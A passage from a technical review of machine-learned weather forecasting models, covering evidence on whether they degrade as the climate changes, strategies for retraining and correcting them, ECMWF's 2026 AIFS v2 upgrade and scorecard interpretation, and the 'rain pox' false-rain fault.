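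With a day-to-day correlation of 0.5, the service would have to triple the alarm levels to keep persistent random errors from setting off the alarm too often, and all these waits would roughly triple. Suppose a service keeps 36 separate totals, one for each combination of six regions, day or night, and all days, hot days or cold days. If the totals were independent, the middle setting would produce about three false alarms a year and the last about one every three years. The last setting would detect a 0.1 K shift after about 11 months on average, instead of seven.

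### Winter forecasts that are too cold

Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, tested whether forecasts from two learned models reflected the older climate of their training data. Pangu-Weather was trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, and a later version of FourCastNet on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They compared the models' forecasts of daily average temperature near the ground with ERA5 for the five winters from December 2020 to February 2025, over all land except Greenland and Antarctica. These winters came about 25 years after the middle of the training period. The table gives the average bias in K.

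| Days and lead time | FourCastNet | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| All days, 2 days ahead | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| All days, 9 days ahead | −0.45 | −0.07 |
| Hottest tenth, 9 days ahead | −0.91 | −0.34 |
| Coldest tenth, 9 days ahead | near 0 | +0.12 |

Landsberg and Barnes also searched ERA5 for the five-year period that most resembled the forecasts. The best match was 15 to 20 years earlier, and 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with the noise and correlation of the example above, five winters are enough to estimate the average bias to within about 0.02 K.

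It is less clear that ageing caused the bias. The forecasts started from the analyses of NOAA's Global Forecast System, the US physics-based model, while both learned models had trained on ERA5. If the US analyses are colder than ERA5 over land in winter, or differ in some other way that affects the models, the forecasts could be too cold regardless of the models' age. Landsberg and Barnes checked that a nine-day persistence forecast matches the present climate, but that forecast repeats ERA5 temperatures, so it cannot reveal a fault in the US analyses. Pangu-Weather's average bias shrank between day two and day nine, which fits a mismatch at the start better than a steady pull towards an older climate, but FourCastNet's bias grew.

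The weather models also have no baseline, because the study scored them only on 2020 to 2025. If a model was also 0.35 K too cold in 2018, it has a bias but has not degraded. The lag of 15 to 20 years does not show degradation either, since any cold bias makes a forecast resemble an earlier, colder period.

Landsberg and Barnes attribute the large errors on the hottest days to a shortage of examples. In the training data, cases as cold as the coldest tenth of recent winter temperatures are two to three times as common as cases as hot as the hottest tenth. Smoothing could produce the same pattern, because nine-day forecasts from a model trained to minimize average error tend to vary too little, which makes the hottest forecasts too cold and the coldest too warm. If FourCastNet's forecasts were 0.45 K too cold everywhere and smoothing also pulled both the hottest and coldest tenths 0.45 K toward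 the average, the hottest tenth would be 0.90 K too cold and the coldest tenth would have no bias, almost exactly as observed. Repeating the analysis at two days, when forecasts are less smoothed, would help to separate the explanations.

The third model in the study, ACE2, provides better evidence that old training data can cause a cold bias. It simulates the climate over decades and receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input. Its training data left out 1996 to 2010. Landsberg and Barnes started it from ERA5 in 1940, let it run, and found that its winter land temperatures for the missing years were 0.35 K too cold. The bias was largest in the regions and seasons that had warmed most. ACE2 was also further off on cold days than on hot days, and cold days had warmed more over much of the Northern Hemisphere. A mismatch with US analyses cannot explain any of this. But ACE2 ran freely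 for decades, so its errors are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a two-day forecast.

### Wind forecasts at 12 Norwegian stations

In *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts for years inside and outside the training data. They ran GraphCast and FourCastNet 3 from ERA5 states at 00 UTC for 2016 to 2022, and used HRES as the reference. They scored forecasts of wind speed 10 metres above the ground against 12 weather stations, every six hours up to 72 hours ahead. FourCastNet 3 produces ensembles, but they used a single member.

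Over all 366,585 comparisons, the RMSE was 2.89 m/s for HRES, 2.94 m/s for GraphCast and 2.96 m/s for FourCastNet 3. All three underestimated wind speed on average. In winds of at least 10.8 m/s, their errors roughly doubled. FourCastNet 3 did best in these winds, but its forecasts were still about 5 m/s too low.

The significance of the small differences between the models depends on what the test resamples. When Chen and colleagues resampled days, all three differences were significant. When they resampled stations, only the difference between FourCastNet 3 and HRES was. Resampling days tests whether the result would hold at these 12 stations in other weather, and resampling stations tests whether it would hold at other stations. Errors vary far more between stations than between models, from an RMSE below 1.8 m/s in the sheltered valley at Bardufoss to more than 5 m/s for GraphCast on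 the coastal ridge at Fakken.

All three models had their largest errors in 2020 and did better in the next two years, so 2020 was probably just a hard year. To test for ageing directly, Chen and colleagues extended the learned forecasts back to 2010 and compared the RMSE in training years with that in later years. Neither learned model showed a significant difference, which was 0.010 m/s for FourCastNet 3 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.077 to 0.096) and −0.049 m/s for GraphCast (−0.144 to 0.047).

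These intervals come from seven-day blocks. GraphCast's interval is 0.10 m/s wide with one-day blocks and 0.24 m/s wide with 14-day blocks. It was still widening at 14 days, which suggests that the errors stay correlated for more than a week or two and that even the longest blocks give too narrow an interval.

Chen and colleagues also report how much each learned model's RMSE exceeded that of HRES in each year. The table gives this difference in m/s, with the 95 per cent interval in brackets.

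| Year | FourCastNet 3 | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.023 (−0.016 to 0.060) | 0.018 (−0.014 to 0.047) |
| 2017 | 0.033 (−0.021 to 0.083) | 0.028 (−0.016 to 0.069) |
| 2018 | 0.112 (0.082 to 0.142) | 0.074 (0.050 to 0.098) |
| 2019 | 0.110 (0.073 to 0.147) | 0.056 (0.019 to 0.094) |
| 2020 | 0.076 (0.040 to 0.112) | 0.044 (0.007 to 0.079) |
| 2021 | 0.066 (0.026 to 0.105) | 0.027 (−0.016 to 0.067) |
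| 2022 | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) | 0.065 (0.039 to 0.092) |

The gap widened abruptly in 2018. Its average rose from 0.028 m/s in the first two years to 0.091 m/s in the last five for FourCastNet 3, and from 0.023 to 0.053 m/s for GraphCast. The gap shrank from 2018 to 2021, and Chen and colleagues point out that it shows no consistent upward trend, which counts against gradual ageing.

A step could come from leakage, since 2018 is the first year GraphCast had not trained on. FourCastNet 3's training data end a year earlier, in 2016, but its gap was still small in 2017. That points to a cause that affected both comparisons, such as an improvement in HRES, which ECMWF upgraded during these years. The evidence is weak, because the interval for 2017 reaches 0.083 m/s and FourCastNet's developers used 2017 as a test year, which may have influenced its design. Scoring the ERA5 forecasts at the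 same stations would show whether HRES had changed.

The test also has little power to detect a moderate decline, because most of the error at these stations does not come from the forecast. ERA5's own winds, with no forecast involved, miss the station measurements by an RMSE of 2.71 m/s, since a grid cell many kilometres wide cannot represent a fjord. GraphCast's forecasts differ from ERA5 by 1.14 m/s. If the two errors are independent, they combine to

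√(2.71² + 1.14²) ≈ 2.94 m/s

which is exactly GraphCast's error at the stations. A 10 per cent increase in the forecast part would raise the total by only 0.05 m/s, well within the uncertainty of the test. The forecast part would have to grow by about 20 per cent before the test was likely to notice, so the study rules out a large decline in wind forecasts but not a modest one.

### Why both results can hold

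The two studies measured different things, so they do not contradict each other.

| | Landsberg and Barnes | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Bias of temperature | RMSE of wind speed |
| Place and season | Nearly all land, December to February | 12 stations in northern Norway, all year |
| Forecasts start from | US analyses | ERA5 |
| Truth | ERA5 | Station measurements |
| Question | Is the model too cold now? | Has the error grown since training ended? |

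Given how bias and RMSE are calculated, a cold bias of 0.35 K would barely change an RMSE, and Chen and colleagues did not score temperature. Warming also changes temperatures more directly than it changes winds.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, trained Aurora, a learned model with 1.3 billion parameters, on ERA5 data for 1959 to 1968 only, froze it, and ran it on the weather of 1969 to 2022. For several kinds of variable, they measured how far each year's distribution had moved from that of the training years, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They correlated this distance with the frozen model's mean squared error.

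| Variable | Correlation between climate shift and error |
|---|---|
| Temperature about 1.5 km up | 0.89 |
| 500 hPa height | 0.87 |
| Temperature near the ground | 0.84 |
| Wind, four measures | 0.40 to 0.58 |
| Sea-level pressure | 0.06 |

If newer models behave the same way, a test on wind should find much less ageing than a test on temperature. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a change in the overall distribution is a poor measure for sea-level pressure, because pressure errors depend mostly on where the highs and lows are.

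The correlations do not prove that warming caused the errors, because any two quantities that rise over 54 years will correlate. ERA5 also changed during that time as satellite data were added. Xiong and colleagues kept correcting a second version of Aurora with its own recent errors. Its mean squared error for temperature stayed near 0.25 K² while the frozen model's rose from about 0.30 to 0.37 K², which suggests that the later years were not simply harder to forecast. But the corrections would adapt to new satellites as well as to a warmer climate, so this comparison does not show whether satellites or warming caused the frozen model's error to rise.

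The effect is also small for such an old model. The rise corresponds to an RMSE increase from about 0.55 to 0.61 K over five decades, for a model trained on only ten years of data. AIFS trains on more than 40 years of data and stays in use for one or two years.

### Stable skill in a 46-year archive

*UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset (1979–2024)* seems to offer the most direct evidence against ageing. Sudharsan, Singh and colleagues (2025) used the operational version of GraphCast to make a 15-day forecast from ERA5 once a day throughout the period, and scored the forecasts against ERA5. The error in two-day forecasts of 500 hPa height shows no significant trend from 1980 to 2023, and forecasts for more than seven days ahead improved slightly.

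However, the operational version trained on most of the 44 years in the trend, and at most two of them are a fair test, because a frozen model cannot become outdated on weather it trained on. Better observations would also have made ERA5's starting states more accurate over the decades. This could offset a decline, and the trend has no reference forecast to show whether it did.

Sudharsan and colleagues put the error in forecasts of 500 hPa height ten days ahead at 2 to 3 metres. That figure is also doubtful, because the frozen Aurora model tested by Xiong and colleagues was already off by about 3.8 metres after six hours, and errors grow quickly from there.

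Sudharsan and colleagues warn that the model may become stale. They report that versions trained on data up to 2020 do better in recent years than versions frozen in 2017, though they give no numbers. That comparison is more informative than the 44-year trend because it scores two versions on the same weather.

### What would settle whether learned models age

The quickest way to tell slow degradation from a hard year is to fill in part of the grid of training cutoffs and test years. If all of FourCastNet's 0.35 K cold bias in two-day forecasts came from the 25 years between the middle of its training data and the test winters, the bias would grow by 0.35/25, or 0.014 K a year. With the noise and correlation of the earlier example, someone watching one frozen model would need about 12 winters to establish a trend that small, and longer if El Niño and other slow variations added to the noise.

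If two versions of the same design are trained on windows of equal length that end ten years apart, their forecasts for the same days should differ by 0.14 K. Detecting that difference takes about 36 independent days, or 108 calendar days, which is slightly more than one winter. A developer would have to train several copies for each cutoff, because two training runs of the same design can have different biases by chance. Running every copy from both ERA5 and the US analyses would show how much of the bias comes from the starting states. If the older versions were no colder than the newer ones, something other than age would have to explain the cold winters that Landsberg and Barnes found.

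## Deciding when and how to retrain

Proving that a learned model is becoming less accurate can take longer than the model stays in use, so a weather service may have to decide without that proof whether to retrain it. The service can leave the model unchanged, fine-tune it on recent data, retrain it from scratch, or keep correcting its forecasts as new analyses arrive.

Fine-tuning needs far less computing than full retraining. GraphCast's original training took about 900 processor-days. In *Efficient Fine-Tuning of 37-Level GraphCast with the Canadian Global Deterministic Analysis*, Subich (2025) adapted the model to the analyses of Canada's weather service in 37.4 processor-days. Subich deliberately limited the computing because a weather service might not be able to repeat the full training after every upgrade of its analysis system.

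| Option | Computing in a published case | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model frozen | None | A change in the starting analyses raises its errors overnight |
| Fine-tune on recent data | About 37 processor-days for GraphCast (Subich) | The model fits a few recent years too closely and loses skill it had from the long archive |
| Retrain in full | About 900 processor-days for GraphCast (Lam and colleagues) | The new version makes errors that forecasters do not know yet |
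| Correct continuously | About one processor-hour per year of forecasts for Aurora (Xiong and colleagues) | The corrections reproduce faults in the data that serve as the truth |

The processors differ, and Aurora ran on a coarse grid of about 170 km, so these figures show only orders of magnitude. Besides requiring computation, retraining turns recent test years into training years, and the monitoring charts need a new baseline for each new version.

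### What newer data buys

Lam and colleagues trained four versions of GraphCast on ERA5 data starting in 1979 and ending in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, then tested all four on 2021 weather. In forecasts of the 500 hPa height, the version trained through 2017 was still competitive with HRES, and the version trained through 2020 did better.

Lam and colleagues speculate that the later versions had learned recent weather trends, but other explanations are possible. The last version trained on 42 years of data instead of 39, and the added years had better observations. Its training data also ended the day before the test year began, so the training data and the test year both included slow conditions such as the La Niña of 2020–21, the cool counterpart of El Niño. Changes in analysis software cannot have contributed, because all four versions trained on ERA5.

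An experiment at ECMWF tested newer data in fine-tuning. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026) combined the IFS with AIFS. An extra term in the IFS equations pulls the temperature and the rotation of the wind towards an AIFS forecast, with a time scale of 12 hours. The term acts only on patterns more than about 2,000 km across, so the IFS still computes the smaller ones itself.

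Polichtchouk and colleagues used a version of AIFS with 137 height levels and a grid of about 120 km. They fine-tuned one copy on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016 to 2023 and another on those for 2016 to 2020 only. They used each copy to guide daily ten-day IFS forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026. Fine-tuning on the longer period improved skill by up to 10 per cent, with the largest gains in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere. Even with the shorter period, the guided forecasts were consistently better than those of the ordinary IFS.

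The copy fine-tuned on the longer period had 60 per cent more data, and that data ended five months before the test instead of three and a half years. Polichtchouk and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of more data from the effect of more recent data. The analysis software also changed between the two end dates, for example when ECMWF upgraded the IFS in 2021, so only the longer period contained analyses from the newer versions.

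Most of the gain probably came from the extra operational data, or from its closer match to the live analyses, rather than from a changing climate. The main training of this AIFS version used ERA5 up to 2022, so the copy fine-tuned on 2016 to 2020 had probably already trained on the weather of 2021 and 2022, though not on ECMWF's operational analyses of those years.

A third copy, fine-tuned on 2019 to 2023, would separate the first two effects. Repeating the comparison with ERA5 for the same years would show how much the changes in software matter.

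The Canadian weather service upgraded its analysis system in July 2019 and again in December 2021, which left Subich two and a half years of consistent data for fine-tuning GraphCast. As a control, Subich also fine-tuned GraphCast on ERA5 for the same dates and tested it on data from 2023, to separate the effect of the Canadian analysis from the effect of using a short, recent period.

Compared with the unmodified GraphCast, this control had a 9 per cent smaller error in 500 hPa height one day ahead and a 9 per cent larger error ten days ahead. Forecasts five days ahead improved during the fine-tuning period, but only part of the improvement lasted into 2022 and 2023, which indicates that the model had over-fitted to the years of that period.

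Fine-tuning GraphCast on recent years can both help and harm it, according to Subich. The model does not receive ocean temperature, sea ice or the composition of the air as inputs, so recent data may let it infer their present influence from other variables. Recent analyses also rest on better observations. But a short period contains few of the atmosphere's rarer patterns, and the model may forget them.

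The control is also weak evidence that better observations helped. The fine-tuned model did no better than the original on dates just before the fine-tuning period, which were also held out of training. If fine-tuning had made GraphCast a better model overall, the gain should have appeared both before and after that period. Subich suggests that the model learned to use information from observations that ERA5 first included in 2020 or 2021.

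### Moving a model to another analysis

When the starting analyses change, retraining can bring much larger gains. Subich ran the unmodified GraphCast from the Canadian analyses of 2023. One day ahead, its error in the 500 hPa height was about 8.5 metres, compared with 5.9 metres for Canada's physics-based forecast. After fine-tuning, GraphCast's error was 5.2 metres.

Much of the difficulty came from water vapour in the stratosphere, above about 100 hPa. The Canadian analyses have a different average amount there than ERA5, and the amount varies much more. GraphCast scales every input by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, both computed from ERA5 for 1979 to 2015. The model learned slowly in early attempts at fine-tuning with these values, so Subich recomputed them from the Canadian data. An operator who only resumed training on new data could easily miss this step.

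The Canadian upgrade of December 2021 also changed the analysis substantially. The fine-tuned model was trained only on data from before the upgrade, yet in 2023 it beat the physics-based forecast in the lower atmosphere at every lead time from one to ten days. A model can therefore still perform well after some upgrades without being retrained.

### ECMWF's upgrade of May 2026

AIFS did not handle the next large ECMWF upgrade as well. IFS Cycle 50r1, which went live in May 2026, made the older AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground up to 20 per cent larger. The upgrade brought a new ocean model, a new sea-ice model, stronger coupling between ocean and atmosphere, and a better representation of snow on sea ice. Chantry and colleagues note that it changed the system's biases more than a typical upgrade does.

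ECMWF itself caused this shift, so its developers could prepare for it. They had analyses from early versions of the new cycle for about five months of 2024. Clare and colleagues give the exact periods as mid-May to September and December. The developers tried two ways of using these data:

- They added a last round of fine-tuning that used only the prototype analyses.
- They mixed the prototype analyses with the older operational ones in the final steps of training.

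Mixing worked better than the separate round, whose result depended on the learning rate (how far each training example moves the model's parameters). At some learning rates the model over-fitted the five months of data, and at others it did not properly learn how the new analysis behaves.

The amount of data helps to explain this. At four analyses a day, the prototype periods contain about 680 states, while the 2018 to 2024 operational data that ECMWF used for AIFS ENS 2 contain about 10,200. The prototype data also came mostly from the northern summer. If a training round uses only these data, the model can drift towards one season of one year. In the mixture, they made up only about 6 per cent of the states, unless the developers gave them extra weight, and the older data preserved the model's other skills.

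How good the new AIFS looks depends on the comparison. When ECMWF started both versions of AIFS Single from the new analysis and scored them against it, version 2 was better, so the retraining had worked. Chantry and colleagues also compared version 2, started from the new analysis, with version 1.1, started from the old one. This comparison shows how the whole change affected users. Most scores improved over the first five days, but errors in near-ground temperature in the Arctic were up to 30 per cent larger between January and March 2026. Errors also grew in the tropics, where the ocean coupling had changed.

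The 30 per cent is hard to interpret because ECMWF scored each version against the analysis it had started from, and the new analysis has a different temperature pattern over snow-covered ice. December was the only northern winter month in the prototype data, which Clare and colleagues think explains the remaining loss. Version 2 also smooths its forecasts less, which raises the RMSE even where the forecast is more realistic.

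The damage looks smaller when forecasts are scored against observations. By that measure, the new AIFS ENS still generally forecast temperature near the ground in the Arctic better than the upgraded IFS. But the losses were concentrated over sea ice, where there are few weather stations, so the better result may partly reflect where the measurements come from.

For AIFS version 3, ECMWF plans to use more analyses from the new cycle, covering more of the year. A full year of the cycle's operational analyses will not exist until May 2027.

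### Correcting a frozen model every day

A service can also leave the model's original parameters unchanged and correct its forecasts as each outcome becomes known. The Aurora experiment by Xiong and colleagues used two kinds of correction.

One deals with errors that persist at the same place. For each grid point and variable, a program keeps a running average of recent errors:

new average = (1 − α) · old average + α · latest error  
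α = 1 − 2^(−Δt/H)

Here Δt is the time between updates and H is the half-life, the time it takes for an error's weight to halve. Xiong and colleagues kept separate averages for forecasts that start at 00 and 12 UTC, so each average has one update a day. With their half-life of seven days, α is about 0.09, so the latest error has a weight of 9 per cent. Half-lives of one, 30 and 90 days all gave slightly worse results on average.

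The other correction deals with errors that change with the weather. It adds a small set of adjustable numbers to the last layers of the model. Xiong and colleagues had worked out from the training years which directions in those layers affect the forecast error most, and they allowed changes only in these directions. After every forecast, the program shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the latest error. The corrected forecast is

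frozen forecast + weather-dependent correction + q · average error

where q lies between 0 and 1. The program sets q separately for each variable and raises it when adding the average error would have improved recent forecasts. For temperature near the ground, q gradually approached 1. For wind it stayed below one half.

The running average alone achieved most of the improvement for some variables. The table gives the mean squared error of six-hour forecasts from 1969 to 2022.

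| Variable | Frozen model | With running average only | With the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature near the ground (K²) | 0.327 | 0.258 | 0.252 |
| 500 hPa height (m²) | 14.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Temperature about 1.5 km up (K²) | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.118 |
| West–east wind 10 m above ground (m²/s²) | 0.141 | 0.143 | 0.139 |

For temperature near the ground, the running average achieved 92 per cent of the full method's gain. It made wind forecasts slightly worse, because wind errors seldom persist long enough for last week's average to predict today's error. A service could get much of the benefit with a few lines of code if it applied the correction only to variables whose errors persist. Weather services have long corrected physics-based forecasts in similar ways.

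The experiment exaggerates how much an operational model needs such corrections, because Aurora had only ten years of training data. The corrected model's squared error for temperature near the ground was already about 0.05 K² lower than the frozen model's in the first part of the 54-year run, and 0.075 K² lower on average over the whole run. About two thirds of the average gain was therefore present when the model was still fairly new, and probably came from fixing errors left by the short training period.

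Over the 54 years, the frozen model's squared error rose by roughly 0.0013 K² a year. At that rate, two years of use would add about 0.0026 K², less than 1 per cent of the squared error. AIFS has a much longer training archive, so correcting for ageing would probably help it even less, though correcting its other biases might still help.

The corrections can also make forecasts worse. When Xiong and colleagues raised the learning rate to one and a half times their default, the average squared error rose by 12 per cent. At two and a half times the default it rose by 134 per cent, mostly because of much worse forecasts of geopotential, which is used to calculate the 500 hPa height. A live service would have to choose the learning rate before knowing what weather was coming.

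A fault in the data used as the truth is harder to notice, because the forecasts would still score well against the faulty analysis. Suppose a failing instrument makes the analysis 1 K too warm in one region for 30 days. With a half-life of seven days and q at 1, the running average adds about 0.95 K of false warming to the forecasts by the end of that period. About half of it remains a week after engineers repair the instrument.

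The same mechanism would remove a constant bias after an upgrade just as quickly, which could be useful while the service prepares a new version. The Aurora study does not test this, because ERA5's software never changed during the 54 years. A model that changes every day is also harder to approve and monitor. The service would have to keep running a frozen copy, because the corrections would otherwise hide the decline the service wants to measure.

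### A new training archive

Most learned models will soon need to change their main training data. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) announces a successor to ERA5. ERA6 will go back to at least 1950, with a grid spacing of 14 km instead of ERA5's 31 km. It uses IFS Cycle 49r2, eight generations after ERA5's 41r2, and includes ocean and sea-ice models, which ERA5 lacks.

A model trained on ERA6 should face a smaller change in its input data when it moves to operational analyses. ERA6 could also supply many winters of data with a coupled ocean and sea ice, whereas the AIFS prototype data include only one December. But ERA6 predates Cycle 50r1, so it may not represent snow on sea ice in the same way, and fine-tuning on operational analyses will still be necessary.

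Developers cannot switch from ERA5 to ERA6 all at once, because the first parts of ERA6, which ECMWF expects to publish towards the end of 2027, cover only 2007 onwards. Training on these alone would leave out nearly three decades of the data developers usually use. Joining ERA5 up to 2006 to ERA6 from 2007 would put an abrupt change of software in the middle of the training data. It is probably safest to keep training on ERA5 until the earlier years of ERA6 arrive, and meanwhile to test the new data in fine-tuning.

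Monitoring will need a similar transition. Services that judge forecasts relative to ERA5's fixed forecasts will want to run the old and new references side by side for a year or more, so that they don't mistake a change of reference for a change in the model.

### When to retrain

A service can retrain on a fixed schedule, when it measures drift, or when it knows that something upstream of the model will change. Polichtchouk and colleagues recommend periodic retraining and add that significant changes to the analysis may also require retraining.

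Upstream changes deserve priority because their effect is large and their date is known. The Cycle 50r1 upgrade alone could worsen AIFS's temperature forecasts more than five decades of ageing worsened Aurora's, whose typical error rose by about 11 per cent. The models and lead times differ, but the contrast is large enough to guide a decision. Before each upgrade, the service should run its frozen model from prototype and current analyses for the same dates. If errors are clearly higher with the prototype analyses, a retrained version has to be ready on the day of the upgrade, as AIFS version 2 was.

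This requires prototype analyses that are available early enough and cover more than one season. Five months of analyses were enough to prevent most of the damage in 2026, but not for AIFS to learn Arctic winter conditions. A good plan would therefore include a second round of fine-tuning after the upgraded system has run for a full year.

Between upgrades, it is better to fine-tune the model once a year than to wait for evidence that it has declined. If the gain of up to 10 per cent in the hybrid experiment came evenly from its three extra years of data, each year added about 3 per cent at most, and only in the regions that gained most. Correcting for slow ageing adds even less, and the ageing is hard to measure. Yearly fine-tuning captures these small gains with little computing. Doing it more often makes little sense, because a few more months add little data and every version needs testing.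 Subich's control is a reason to keep older years in the training data and to check forecasts at ten days as well as at one.

Operators should investigate measured drift before they retrain. A small shift takes so many months to set off an alarm that yearly retraining would often have replaced the model first. An earlier alarm probably means that something changed abruptly, most likely in the input.

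The right response then depends on whether the cause will last. The altered soil moisture that contributed to "rain pox" came from a new IFS version, so the model had to handle it from then on. If a failing satellite instrument had instead distorted the soil moisture input for a month, it would have been better to repair the input and leave the model alone, because retraining on that month would have built the fault into the model's next version.

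## Approving a new version and guarding its inputs

After developers retrain a model, the weather service has to decide whether to put it into daily use, and then replace the old version without breaking the programs that read its forecasts. ECMWF did both when it moved to AIFS version 2 in May 2026. It had seen a failure a year earlier, when version 1.0 began to forecast rain under clear skies.

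### From announcement to switch-on

A release candidate is a finished new version that a service runs beside the old one before replacing it. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, a set of webinar slides by Altintas, Kuilman and colleagues (2026), gave users the timetable for the 2026 upgrade. The date of 14 April comes from ECMWF's *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | ECMWF declares IFS Cycle 50r1 ready and announces it to users |
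| Late January 2026 | ECMWF announces AIFS version 2 |
| 19 February | The release candidate phase of the IFS begins |
| 26 February and 12 March | Webinars on scores and new products, then on test data |
| Late March (planned) | The AIFS release candidate phase begins, to last about one working month |
| 14 April | First AIFS ENS 2 test run that ECMWF considers representative |
| 5 May | ECMWF stops accepting changes to users' data orders |
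| 12 May, 06 UTC | Both systems switch over |

During the release candidate phase, ECMWF ran two complete chains side by side, one with the old IFS and the old AIFS models and the other with Cycle 50r1 and both version 2 models. The test forecasts carried their own version numbers, and ECMWF told users not to put them into operational services or post them on social media.

Users with direct access tested their data orders in a copy of the ordering system and then pressed a button marked "Ready to Migrate". If they did not press it, ECMWF kept their old order and made only unavoidable changes, so their forecasts would still arrive but some files might be missing. Anyone who waited for representative AIFS ENS data had three weeks to test before the orders were frozen.

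The two systems had to change on the same day because the older AIFS performed worse when it started from Cycle 50r1 analyses. AIFS ENS made its 00 UTC forecast on 12 May with version 1 and its 06 UTC forecast with version 2.

Users found some faults only after the switch and reported them in ECMWF's forum thread *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (2026). One user noticed that the free AIFS data now began at longitude 0° instead of 180° west. A program that finds places by counting columns would have read the weather from the other side of the globe, giving London the forecast for the Aleutian Islands. ECMWF called this an unintended side effect and corrected it after four runs. Another user could not find the ensemble averages. ECMWF staff first checked hour 240 and found them there, but they were missing for all later hours. Neither fault affected the model's accuracy, so accuracy scores would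 not have revealed them.

ECMWF also dropped snow depth from version 2. It had planned to add the variable, and the test files contained it, but the developers could not solve its problems in time.

### How to read a scorecard

Before a release, developers run the old and new versions on the same past dates and summarise the comparison in a scorecard, a table of coloured cells. In Moldovan and colleagues' scorecard for AIFS Single 1.1, each row gives one score for one forecast quantity, such as the RMSE of temperature near the ground. The columns are grouped into the northern extratropics, the southern extratropics and the tropics, and each group has one column for each lead time from one to ten days.

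Blue cells mark improvements and red cells losses. For an error score, the change is

change = (S_old − S_new) / S_old

so a fall in RMSE from 2.00 to 1.90 K counts as a 5 per cent improvement. A frame around a cell means that the difference is statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. A suffix on each row shows whether the truth was the analysis or observations.

One score measures how strongly the forecasts depart from climatology. It has its own colours, purple for an increase and green for a decrease, because neither is good in itself. If the RMSE cells are blue and these cells are green, the new version may have improved its RMSE by smoothing its forecasts.

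A scorecard with 20 rows, three regions and ten lead times has 600 cells. If the two versions were equally good, about 30 cells would have frames by chance. Errors at day five resemble errors at day six, so these false signals tend to come in runs and look like a pattern.

Regional averages can also hide a loss. Suppose the error in temperature near the ground grows by 30 per cent in the Arctic and shrinks by 5 per cent in the rest of the area north of 20°N. The Arctic makes up about an eighth of that area. If errors were equally large everywhere to begin with, the ratio of the new mean squared error to the old one is

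0.875 × 0.95² + 0.125 × 1.30² ≈ 1.00

and the cell would show no change. A service whose users include Arctic shipping needs a separate column for the Arctic.

### Accepting worse scores

Hardly any new version improves every cell of its scorecard. The slides *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) include the scorecards for the physics-based half of the upgrade. The IFS ensemble's forecasts of near-ground temperature, humidity and cloud cover improved by 1 to 5 per cent in most regions, but several other scores got worse.

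| Quantity | Loss | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wind near the ground | 1–3 per cent | Partly the smaller spread of the ensemble, whose average improved slightly |
| Rain | 1–3 per cent | Partly the smaller spread, and light rain that the model now forecasts more often |
| Winds high above the tropics | 1 per cent | Slightly smaller spread |
| Temperature near the ground in the tropics | 1–5 per cent | None given |

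ECMWF had deliberately reduced the spread of the wind forecasts because it considered the old spread too wide and users cared about the problem. Rain forecasts improved on days with more than 10 mm, but the loss on light amounts was larger. When showers form over the sea, the new version also carries them further inland, which the old one often failed to do. A flood forecaster would probably accept this trade-off, but a user who needs to know whether it will stay dry might not.

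ECMWF made a similar choice with AIFS Single 2. Clare and colleagues report that its forecasts are less smooth than the previous version's and that it now correctly reproduces the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. In the previous version, air moved up and down too fast at the top of the atmosphere. These improvements did not lead directly to better verification scores, and Clare and colleagues conclude that developers also need to examine physical diagnostics.

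Accepting a worse score for a more realistic forecast is reasonable, since squared error rewards smooth forecasts. But developers could use realism to excuse almost any loss. The Hadley circulation is a good argument because ECMWF could measure vertical air speeds in both versions and compare them with the speeds expected from physics. A claim of greater realism without such a measurement should not count in a release decision.

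ECMWF's published timetable shows that it declared Cycle 50r1 ready in September 2025, five months before the release candidate phase. It does not identify the person or committee responsible for that decision, or any loss that would have stopped the release. Users can judge the explanations for the red cells but cannot tell which losses ECMWF would have refused to accept.

Outsiders also have difficulty repeating the tests. One forum user wanted to run AIFS 1.1 from both old and new analyses for the northern summer of 2024, a period ECMWF had used to prepare version 2, but could find Cycle 50r1 data in the archive only from November 2025 onwards.

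### Rain under clear skies

AIFS Single 1.0, in operation from 25 February 2025, was the first version to use soil moisture and soil temperature as input. Pinnington (2026), who works on the model at ECMWF, recalls in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS* that it performed very well at first. It then began to forecast false rain, which ECMWF staff named "rain pox".

ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* reports that the false rain appeared repeatedly at the same grid points, including one in the Fens in eastern England and one in southern Mongolia, even under high pressure and cloudless skies. The false amounts were usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. They did not appear in every run, and they could occur at the start, middle or end of a 15-day forecast. When real rain fell at such a point, the model seems to have added the false rain to it.

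The model had learned to infer rain from wet soil. Rain wets the soil, so the two occur together in the training data, and a model cannot learn from this alone which one causes the other. ECMWF attributes the fault to training that put too much weight on soil moisture. The model's structure may have made the fault more persistent. AIFS feeds its soil moisture forecast back in as input at every step, but not its rain forecast, so a wrong soil moisture value could produce rain at many later steps.

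The faulty link did little harm until a new IFS cycle changed the soil moisture in the starting analyses. That cycle must have been 49r1, the only one to go into operation between November 2024 and May 2026. ECMWF Newsletter 181 lists a revised soil moisture analysis among the changes in Cycle 49r1.

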